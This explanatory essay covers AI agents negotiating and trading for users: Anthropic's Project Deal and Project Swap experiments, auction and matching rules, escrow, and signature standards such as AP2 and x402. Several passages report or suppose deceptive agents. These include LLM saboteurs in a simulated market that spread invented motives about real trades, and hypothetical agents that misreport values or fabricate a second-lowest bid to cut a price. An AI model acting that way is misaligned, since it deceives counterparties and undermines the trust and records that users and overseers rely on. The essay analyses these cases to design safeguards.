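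Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market that had almost no rules. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a chat channel for a week, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. When surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

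Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, without telling participants how the copies differed. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. This let Anthropic compare how the same people and goods fared with a strong agent and a weak one.

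| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more |
| Price of the same item when the agent sold it | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when the agent bought it | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 against 4.06 |

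The median price was $12, so a weak agent cost its user about a fifth of a typical item's price. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic cautions that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Differences in what was sold may also explain much of the gap between the average price Opus sellers got from Haiku buyers ($24.18) and from Opus buyers ($18.63). That gap was $5.55, but when Anthropic compared sales of the same item, having a Haiku buyer raised the price by only $2.45.

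### Why a worse deal looked fair

The fairness ratings were almost identical, although the people with weaker agents had paid more and received less. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets side by side, without naming the models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants may therefore have had some sense of the gap, but it clearly wasn't obvious to them.

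The person selling the bicycle knows the least she would accept, and $38 may well be above it. But she can't recognise $38 as a poor price unless she knows that the buyer would have paid $65. Ana has the same problem after any free negotiation.

Anthropic could see the gap only because it ran the market more than once. A platform could offer its users a similar check by re-running finished negotiations with other models and reporting the range of prices. The platform or an auditor would have to do the re-runs, because they require the other side's private instructions. Each negotiation would also have to be re-run many times with each model, because two runs with the same model can end differently.

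Users couldn't close the gap by giving better instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Buyers who did the same paid no less than other buyers. In a later experiment with second-hand books, Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

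### What an agent learns from a short interview

One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second snowboard was presumably worth far less to him than the first. A strategy-proof auction wouldn't have prevented this purchase.

Project Swap measured how well agents understood their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' own. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their users.

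After a short interview with its user, an agent choosing between two books picks the one the user likes less about four times in ten. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short interview, but guessing would be right half the time. Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their users. In a market like this, a few more good interview questions would probably help more than a better trading rule.

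A platform could run the same ranking test before it lets agents trade. Ten items are enough to compare two interview styles across many users, but too few to judge any one agent reliably. An agent that ranked ten books at random would match its user on 28 or more of the 45 pairs about one time in five. The platform would have to ask about more items to score each user's agent separately.

### Haggling or a central clearing rule

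When agents approach one another individually, who trades with whom depends partly on timing. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a market simulated at Microsoft in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The best models came close to the greatest possible total benefit only under ideal search conditions, and their results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

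Suppose Ana's agent buys a bicycle for $95 a minute before an offer arrives for an equally good one at $80. The purchase is within her mandate, and nothing in the log looks wrong unless the log also includes offers that arrived after the purchase. A platform can remove the reward for speed by collecting offers until a fixed time and showing them all at once.

With a central clearing rule, agents submit prices and the operator works out who trades and what they pay, so agents don't look for partners themselves. McAfee's double auction does this in a way that makes honest bidding the best strategy, but it needs several buyers and sellers of the same item.

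Erdogan and colleagues tested a simpler clearing rule. Three buyers' agents and three sellers' agents each submitted one price at the same time. The rule paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its own bid and ask if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy under this rule, just as it isn't when two agents split the difference.

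The agents nevertheless did very well when they knew little about one another. In one version, each agent knew its own value or cost and the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In another, it also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that five of the ten models achieved over 30 markets.

| Model | Agents know the rankings | Agents know all values and costs |
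|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

Of the ten models, only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with full information. The rule still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, since the pairs would have captured over 99% of the possible gain if they had all traded. Trades failed because buyers bid less than sellers asked. For example, suppose Ana values Ben's bicycle at $100 and his cost is $60. If their agents know both figures, Ana's may bid $65 and Ben's may ask $95, each hoping to take most of the $40 surplus. They then don't trade, and neither side gets any of the surplus.

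Most of the damage occurred when the potential gains from trade were largest. When the least valuable worthwhile trade was worth $35 to $50, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full information. The pattern also held when different models traded with each other, and all six combinations Erdogan and colleagues tried lost between 5 and 15 percentage points.

The clearing rule is partly responsible. Under McAfee's rule, Ana's best bid is $100 whether or not her agent knows Ben's cost, so in theory disclosure shouldn't change any bids. Erdogan and colleagues didn't test such a rule with agents. The matching experiments by Hoshino and colleagues offer some support for this prediction, because agents that knew everyone's preferences still mostly ranked honestly under deferred acceptance.

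### What agents should see of one another

Hiding all information can also make trades worse. When the agents in the study by Erdogan and colleagues bartered several goods, they first had to work out which exchange would benefit both sides. With ten goods, there are many possible exchanges, and nine of the ten models did better when they knew the other side's exact values. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gain rose from 64% to 80%.

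With only two goods, knowing which one the other side preferred was usually enough. The effect of more detail depended on the model. Knowing the exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's share from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. GPT-6 Sol's agents used it to make more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, the average number of these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation.

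A marketplace can separate the information sellers need to make a suitable offer from the information that helps them raise the price. Ana's agent can safely publish that she needs a medium frame, would like delivery and doesn't care about colour. Her $100 limit would only help a seller charge her more. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact figures only to the sellers in their auctions, the sellers' share of the gains rose with all four models they tested. It fell when only the buyers had the figures.

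Past prices are a borderline case. They give a weak agent some idea of what a used bicycle is worth, but they also make it easier for sellers to collude.

### Making sure that both sides deliver

A good price doesn't help Ana if Ben takes her money and keeps the bicycle. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market where this could happen. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. They bartered with a limited set of neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Every agent was prompted to care only about its own total benefit.

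The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. The agents could always talk to each other. Ng and Shen added four agents programmed to cheat after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

| Rule added to conversation | Honest agents' average total |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats and find new partners | 1,352 |
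| An automatic regulator fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

The mediator works like an escrow service, which holds Ana's payment until Ben has handed over the bicycle. It is free to use and adds one step, while contracts require proposal, review, signature and delivery. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 with a mediator and 12,563 with conversation alone. They also breached 21% of the contracts that fell due, despite the penalty.

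Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, and a later result suggests how much the totals can vary. When they replaced the programmed cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market, the first version of these saboteurs raised the honest agents' total by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs provided extra trading partners, but chance is at least as plausible. That increase is about as large as the mediator's 15% lead over the second-placed rule, so the order of neighbouring rows in the table isn't reliable, though the gap between the top and bottom rows is more convincing.

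The most effective of six sabotage prompts reduced the honest agents' total by 13%. Agents given this prompt cited real trades from the public record and invented motives for them. For example, they claimed that a trusted partner was saving its best deals for someone else. The victims could verify the trades but not the motives, and they traded less with one another. A platform can limit such attacks by restricting messages between agents to offers and facts about the item.

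In the simulation, the mediator was code that always applied its rules. A real escrow service also has to be honest, but Ana can check that her money didn't move until the bicycle arrived, which is most of what matters to her.

### Safe rules for a second-hand market

Suppose an office wanted to hold a sale like Project Deal, but with rules that let participants see that honesty is safe. For a single item that several people want, it could use an ascending clock auction that starts at the seller's minimum price. Haiku should be able to bid in this auction about as well as Opus.

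The clock would help some sellers with weak agents too. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. If two buyers were willing to pay at least $65, a clock would have reached $65 from either starting price.

If only one buyer is interested, however, the clock stops at the minimum price, so the result depends on how well the seller's agent chose that minimum. This would be common in a small market, since the agents in Project Deal sold fewer than 40% of their listings. The extra deals that Opus made may also come partly from skill at finding things its users want, which no payment rule can equalise.

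The clock auction is also no longer obviously safe when Ana is choosing between items. Suppose she needs one bicycle and would pay $100 for a touring bicycle or $80 for a folding one. Both are being auctioned at the same time, and the clocks are at $75 and $50. At these prices, the folding bicycle offers the larger gain, $30 against $25. But if her agent gives up the touring bicycle, the price of the folding one may rise above $80 and leave her with nothing. If it stays in both auctions, she may have to pay for two bicycles. Her agent has to guess how far each price will rise, and Ana can't tell from the log whether it guessed sensibly.

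Posted prices solve this problem if buyers' agents take turns in random order to choose from what is left. If the touring bicycle costs $85 and the folding one $60, Ana would gain $15 from the first and $20 from the second, so her agent takes the folding one. Her agent can also buy a bundle. If Ana needs both a bicycle and a child trailer, and both are still available, it can add up the two prices and buy both or neither.

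The weakness is that the order of turns decides who gets what. Someone ahead of Ana may take the trailer for a gain of $1 when it would have completed a bundle worth $40 more to her than its price. To avoid this, the platform would have to compare combinations of bids before selling anything, and participants could then no longer see for themselves that honest play is safe. The VCG auction can compare combinations this way, but its rules are harder to follow and bidders can exploit it by using false names.

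Items with many attributes cause a different difficulty. Used bicycles differ in size, rust, brakes, colour and distance from Ana's home, but an auction accepts only one number per bicycle, so her agent has to combine all of these into a dollar value for each listing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that the main constraint on market design has moved over time from traders' rationality to speed, then to control over transaction order, and now to how many dimensions participants can report on.

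Until now, Ana could check a bid by comparing it with the $100 she had stated. But if the agent estimates that a rusty bicycle in the next town is worth $70 to her, she learns very little from seeing that it bid $70. Strategy-proof rules make it safe for the agent to report its estimate, but they don't ensure that the estimate is correct. A simple fix is for the agent to show her the one or two bicycles it intends to bid on and ask for her limit on each. This takes about a minute of her attention and lets her check the bids as before.

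### Swapping without money

A book swap doesn't need prices. In Project Swap, people brought books they wanted to give away, so the organisers could have pooled the books and let the agents choose in random order. Under this mechanism, called serial dictatorship, it is as obvious as it can be that honesty is the best strategy. Agents don't have to pitch, haggle or predict what others want, so a strong negotiator has no advantage.

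The method works less well if people care about what they bring. Suppose Dara contributes an atlas she is fond of and draws the last turn, when only a printer manual is left. She would have been better off staying away. Top trading cycles would protect her, because at worst she would keep the atlas, but no order of questions makes honesty obviously safe under that rule. The organisers therefore have to choose between a rule that makes honesty obviously safe and one that guarantees nobody loses by joining.

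Letting Dara withdraw the atlas before the draw would not solve the problem, because she would have to decide without knowing which books will be left when her turn comes.

Choosing in turn also suits people who can't describe what they like. When Dara's turn comes, the agent can send her a list of the remaining books and let her pick, so a bad interview does no harm. But if each of 69 people takes an hour to answer, the swap takes almost three days, whereas agents alone could finish it in minutes. An agent could save time by asking only when it can't decide between its top choices, but Project Swap gives no reason to assume that agents can detect their own uncertainty.

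### Equal budgets

None of these rules corrects for differences in users' wealth. If agents bid for something everyone needs, such as computing time, users with more money will get more of it, even in an honest auction. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency for their agents to spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

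The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power. The auction succeeds if its outcome passes the *envy test*, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets make it possible to pass. If everyone has 100 tokens and faces the same prices, Ana could have bought whatever anyone else bought, so she has no reason to envy them.

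Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win, so users could still fare unequally. Project Deal provides some evidence for this. Everyone started with $100, but people with stronger agents got better prices, although the agents haggled instead of bidding in an auction.

A clever agent could also gain in an auction. Suppose two users, Noor and Tom, have 100 tokens each, and two computers are free for 60 hours each. Noor can use either computer, but Tom's program runs only on the second. The operator asks both agents how much an hour on each computer is worth and sets prices at which their tokens buy exactly the available hours. If both agents are honest, 60 hours on either computer cost 100 tokens, and Noor gets all the hours on the first computer and Tom all the hours on the second.

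Now suppose Noor's agent falsely reports that an hour on the second computer is worth three times as much to her as an hour on the first. The operator then charges 50 tokens for all 60 hours on the first computer and 150 for all 60 on the second. Noor's agent spends 50 tokens on all 60 hours of the first computer and its other 50 on 20 hours of the second. Tom's 100 tokens buy the remaining 40 hours, so Noor gets 80 hours instead of 60 and Tom gets 40 instead of 60.

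The outcome still passes the envy test because Noor's 20 hours on the second computer are worth less to Tom than his own 40, so Tom can't use the test to tell whether Noor's agent was honest. The operator could protect him by choosing a strategy-proof rule, such as letting users take turns picking blocks of time under a fixed limit, but such a rule would respond less closely to how much each person wants each block.

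The currency also has to stay separate from ordinary money to keep budgets equal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might be able to exchange the two under regulation, but a rich user could then buy more tokens. They also point out that the auction counts only the preferences of people who take part, so it would need another way to account for people who have no agent or don't want one.

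## Recording what the person authorised and what the agents agreed

Whatever rules a marketplace uses, Ana can check a purchase afterwards only from records such as her instruction, her agent's bids and the price. If she and the platform disagree, a log that either of them could have edited is weak evidence. A *digital signature* is better evidence because only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed a document and whether the document has changed since. The main standards for agent commerce in late 2026 differ in what they require the parties to sign.

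### Messages between agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to a fund under the Linux Foundation, connects an agent to tools and data. Ana's budget could reach her agent this way. But *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to sign the policies it carries. Anyone relying on an MCP log therefore has to trust whoever kept it.

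Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents. Google introduced it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation has governed it since June 2025. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* that describes its provider, skills and security requirements. Version 1.0 introduced signed cards to prevent impersonation, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, but *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes signature checking as optional. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists validating cards at scale as an open question.

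A signed card can show who provides Ben's agent, but not that the agent made a particular offer. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that A2A credentials belong to the connection between two agents, and that each agent authenticates only its direct contact. Suppose the platform's agent passes on an offer from Ben's agent to sell at $80. Ana's agent has authenticated only the platform's agent, so its saved copy of the message doesn't prove that Ben's agent offered $80.

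A2A also lets agents keep their plans, tools and prompts private, and its specification doesn't define how agents should negotiate. Developers would have to add the message checks that Albayaydh and Zhao tested.

### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording what Ana authorised. Google announced it in September 2025 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, in April 2026, as described in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The current version is 0.2, and according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, two FIDO working groups are continuing to standardise the protocol.

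AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for what the agent may buy and another for how it may pay. A mandate is *open* while it only sets limits and *closed* once it names a specific purchase. Suppose the platform acts as the merchant for Ben's bicycle.

1. Ana's agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the platform and the listing number of Ben's bicycle. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $100 and expires on Friday. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
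2. Ana reads and approves the limits on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model. Either she or the company that provides her agent signs the mandates.
3. The agent bids and wins at $85. This step takes place outside AP2.
4. The platform signs an offer of the bicycle for $85 plus $10 for delivery, $95 in total.
5. The agent accepts by signing two closed mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the offer, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the offer.
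6. The company that holds Ana's payment details checks the $95 against her limit and releases a means of payment. The platform checks the merchant and the listing number.
7. The platform returns a receipt with an order number, and its payment processor returns a signed receipt for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

A $20 delivery charge would have taken the total over Ana's limit, and the check in step 6 would have stopped the purchase before she paid.

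A program has to be able to check the limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* matches items by identification number and ignores the description, so Ana can't authorise "a medium touring bicycle with working brakes". Her agent has to turn that into a list of listing numbers, which won't include a bicycle that someone lists tomorrow. Developers can define new kinds of limit if they supply a method for checking them. That could work for frame size, but no program can tell from a listing whether the brakes work. The expiry date sets a deadline for the agent to buy, but not for Ben to deliver.

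Even the price limit can be recorded wrongly. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who followed that example might write Ana's $100 limit as 100, which means $1. Reading the correct value, 10,000, as dollars would let her agent spend $10,000.

It also matters who signed. In AP2's worked example, the key on the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider, not the user, so the signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's approval. If Ana denies having approved anything, the outcome depends on the provider's own records. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there is still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

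### What the signatures prove

Here is how far the AP2 record supports the four checks that Ana might want to make.

| Check | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Honest play was safe under the rules | Nothing. The mandates don't contain the auction's rules. |
| The agent played as instructed | Little. The record shows what the agent agreed to pay, not what it bid. A bid of $90 instead of $100 would leave the same documents. |
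| The platform applied its rules | Nothing. The platform's signature proves that it charged $85, not that anyone else bid $85. |
| The purchase was within the mandate | Most of it. The record covers the seller, listing number, total price and expiry, but not the bicycle's condition or the delivery date. |

In AP2's example, a user authorises up to $200 for a pair of gold trainers, and thirteen seconds later the agent commits to paying $199. Every signature could be valid even if another shop sold the same trainers for $150.

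The record is still useful in a dispute. If the platform charges Ana $115 or sends a different bicycle, she can produce its signed offer. If she denies that the agent was allowed to buy, the platform can produce the mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone has to keep these documents or how to retrieve them, so Ana's agent should store copies where the platform can't delete them. AP2 also leaves the payment networks to decide who bears a loss.

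Splitting the mandate in two also helps hide Ana's limit. The merchant needs only the checkout mandate, which contains no maximum price, and the agent presents the payment mandate after the merchant has signed its offer. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles. A platform that also runs the trusted surface sees the $100 limit before the auction starts and could invent a rival bid just below it.

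The instruction to buy only one bicycle has a similar weakness. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to obey this rule. The company that holds Ana's payment details should therefore also refuse the same mandate a second time.

### Other payment standards

AP2 needs a shopping protocol around it, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed with several retailers. Under that protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), once both sides agree to use AP2 for a sale, the business must sign its terms and the buyer's side must supply signed mandates. Neither can then switch back to an unsigned checkout.

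OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 so that an agent could complete a purchase inside ChatGPT. The merchant remained the seller of record, so buyers would still have taken complaints to the merchant. According to AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, OpenAI narrowed the protocol in March 2026 to focus on product discovery. Used that way, it helps Ana's agent find a bicycle, but the evidence of what she authorised has to come from the checkout and payment method used afterwards.

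With x402, the agent itself signs the payment. A server answers a request with its price, and the agent sends back the payment in a *stablecoin*, a digital currency that usually tracks the dollar. An intermediary then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, the Linux Foundation confirmed in July 2026 that a foundation for x402 had begun work, with Visa, Mastercard and Google among its founding members.

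An x402 payment proves that the holder of a particular key agreed to pay a specific amount to a specific recipient. It doesn't show what Ana had authorised or whether the goods arrived. If her agent's account holds $500, its signature is as valid on a $300 payment as on an $85 one. AP2 includes sample code that uses x402 for the transfer, and using the two together would add a record of her limits. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes rules for refunds and delayed delivery when agents pay in stablecoins.

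Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the customer authorised an agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so the evidence Ana gets will probably depend on where she shops.

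### The missing allocation layer

None of these standards specifies which of several agents should get the bicycle. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, published in September 2026, Irene Aldridge calls this allocation question the missing layer of agent commerce. Aldridge cites research in which agents that dealt directly with one another, without such a layer, got systematically unbalanced results.

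Aldridge also uses a 1993 experiment to argue that rules matter more than clever traders. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs bid at random in a double auction, with the sole restriction that they could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders did. Aldridge cautions that AI agents running on the same model may all make the same error, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

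Aldridge's own solution asks each agent for a few numbers, such as how much its user cares about performance and design, and matches users to products from those. It is quick, but it isn't strategy-proof, and Aldridge gives an example of a profitable lie. Ana would therefore lose the first of her four checks. (Aldridge works for AbleBlox, which is developing one of the other trading systems that the paper discusses.)

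A common format for recording how a sale was decided would fill this gap better than one allocation rule for all of agent commerce, because a bicycle auction and a book swap need different rules. AP2 lets merchants choose what their signed offers contain, so a platform could already add a hash of its published auction rules and a list of the sealed bids it received. If it later opened those bids, Ana could check that the second-highest was $85. She would still need some assurance that the bids came from real buyers.

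### Paying only for proven delivery

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to go further. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each is one person's submission, and neither has been adopted as a standard.

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) ties payment to proof of delivery. The marketplace holds the buyer's money while the seller does the work. A *verifier*, which may be a program or a person, then checks the delivery and signs a message containing the result and a hash of the evidence. The marketplace pays the seller if the delivery passes and refunds the buyer if it fails. If the verifier doesn't answer within the time limit (30 minutes by default), the marketplace keeps holding the money until a human reviewer decides.

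The verifier's signature proves only that it reported a pass, which could be wrong. If Ben sells the bicycle this way, a program might confirm from the courier's website that a parcel arrived, but it couldn't test the brakes. The seller also suggests what the verifier should look at, and can set an option that skips the automatic check. A marketplace should allow that option only if the buyer agrees.

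Stone acknowledges a conflict of interest when the marketplace controls the verifier and recommends letting the two sides choose an independent verifier together. The draft doesn't make this mandatory.

### A second price that the bidder can't check

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an allocation rule in which an agent that wants work done invites sealed bids, hires the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. Suppose Ana's agent wants 500 photographs of bicycles sorted by type, and three agents bid $30, $42 and $50. The $30 bidder gets the job and should receive $42. As in other second-price auctions, bidders can safely bid their true cost if the second-lowest bid is genuine.

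Here the buyer runs the auction, so the buyer's agent has an incentive to report a second price that is too low. Ana's agent could save $11 by falsely claiming that someone bid $31. To guard against this, Sharma has bidders commit to their bids with hashes and reveal them after the deadline, as in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction. The draft forbids the buyer's agent from adding or changing a bid after seeing the others.

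But the draft gives bidders no way to check this. It doesn't require the buyer to show them the list of hashes before they reveal their bids, or the revealed bids afterwards. The contract that both sides sign contains the price but not the bid that set it. The draft's procedure for challenging and penalising fraud covers the quality of the work, not the choice of price. The $30 bidder would see a valid contract for $31 and couldn't tell that the price should have been $42.

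Publishing the hashes and the revealed bids would prevent Ana's agent from inventing a bid afterwards. The agent could still submit several bids under other names and reveal only the one that suits it. Ferreira and Weinberg deter this by requiring a deposit from every bidder, but Sharma's draft requires one only from the winner.

Sharma's signed contract also includes a hash of the test that the work has to pass. If the test conflicts with the written description, the test takes precedence, so Ana should check it before her agent signs. If the description requires accurate sorting but the test only counts the photographs, badly sorted photographs could still pass.

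### When to ask for approval

AP2 lets Ana approve either the finished purchase or a set of limits in advance. A merchant can also ask her to come back if the request is too vague, for example because it doesn't name a specific product, and a card issuer can ask her to confirm her identity.

In an auction, she should approve the purchase before the bidding starts. If she could refuse the bicycle after winning it, her agent could bid $150 to make sure it won and let her turn down any price she didn't like. Ben might lose the other buyers while he waited for her answer. A final approval doesn't cause this problem when the price is posted or when the negotiation hasn't yet bound her. It gives her a chance to catch the wrong bicycle model or a missing returns policy, but not an invented rival bid.

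Approval also protects Ana only if she reads what she approves, and people often don't. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it. People may look more carefully at a request to spend $95, but probably less carefully if their agent sends several a day.

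If Ana taps to approve without reading, her signature is still valid. Under AP2, the signed documents serve as evidence of what she saw, so a careless approval could count against her in a dispute.

A platform should therefore let software check whatever it can, such as the total price, and ask Ana only about what needs her judgement. For cheap items that she can return, a monthly budget is enough, and AP2 supports one. For a used bicycle, the agent should ask her about the photographs, the condition and her limit before it bids. It should ask again if the seller changes the terms, and show her only what has changed.

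The platform can also measure whether people catch errors in its approval requests. It could give test users a shopping task and send some of them a request with a planted error, such as a child's bicycle instead of an adult's. If most of those users approve it, the platform shouldn't count approval as a safeguard.
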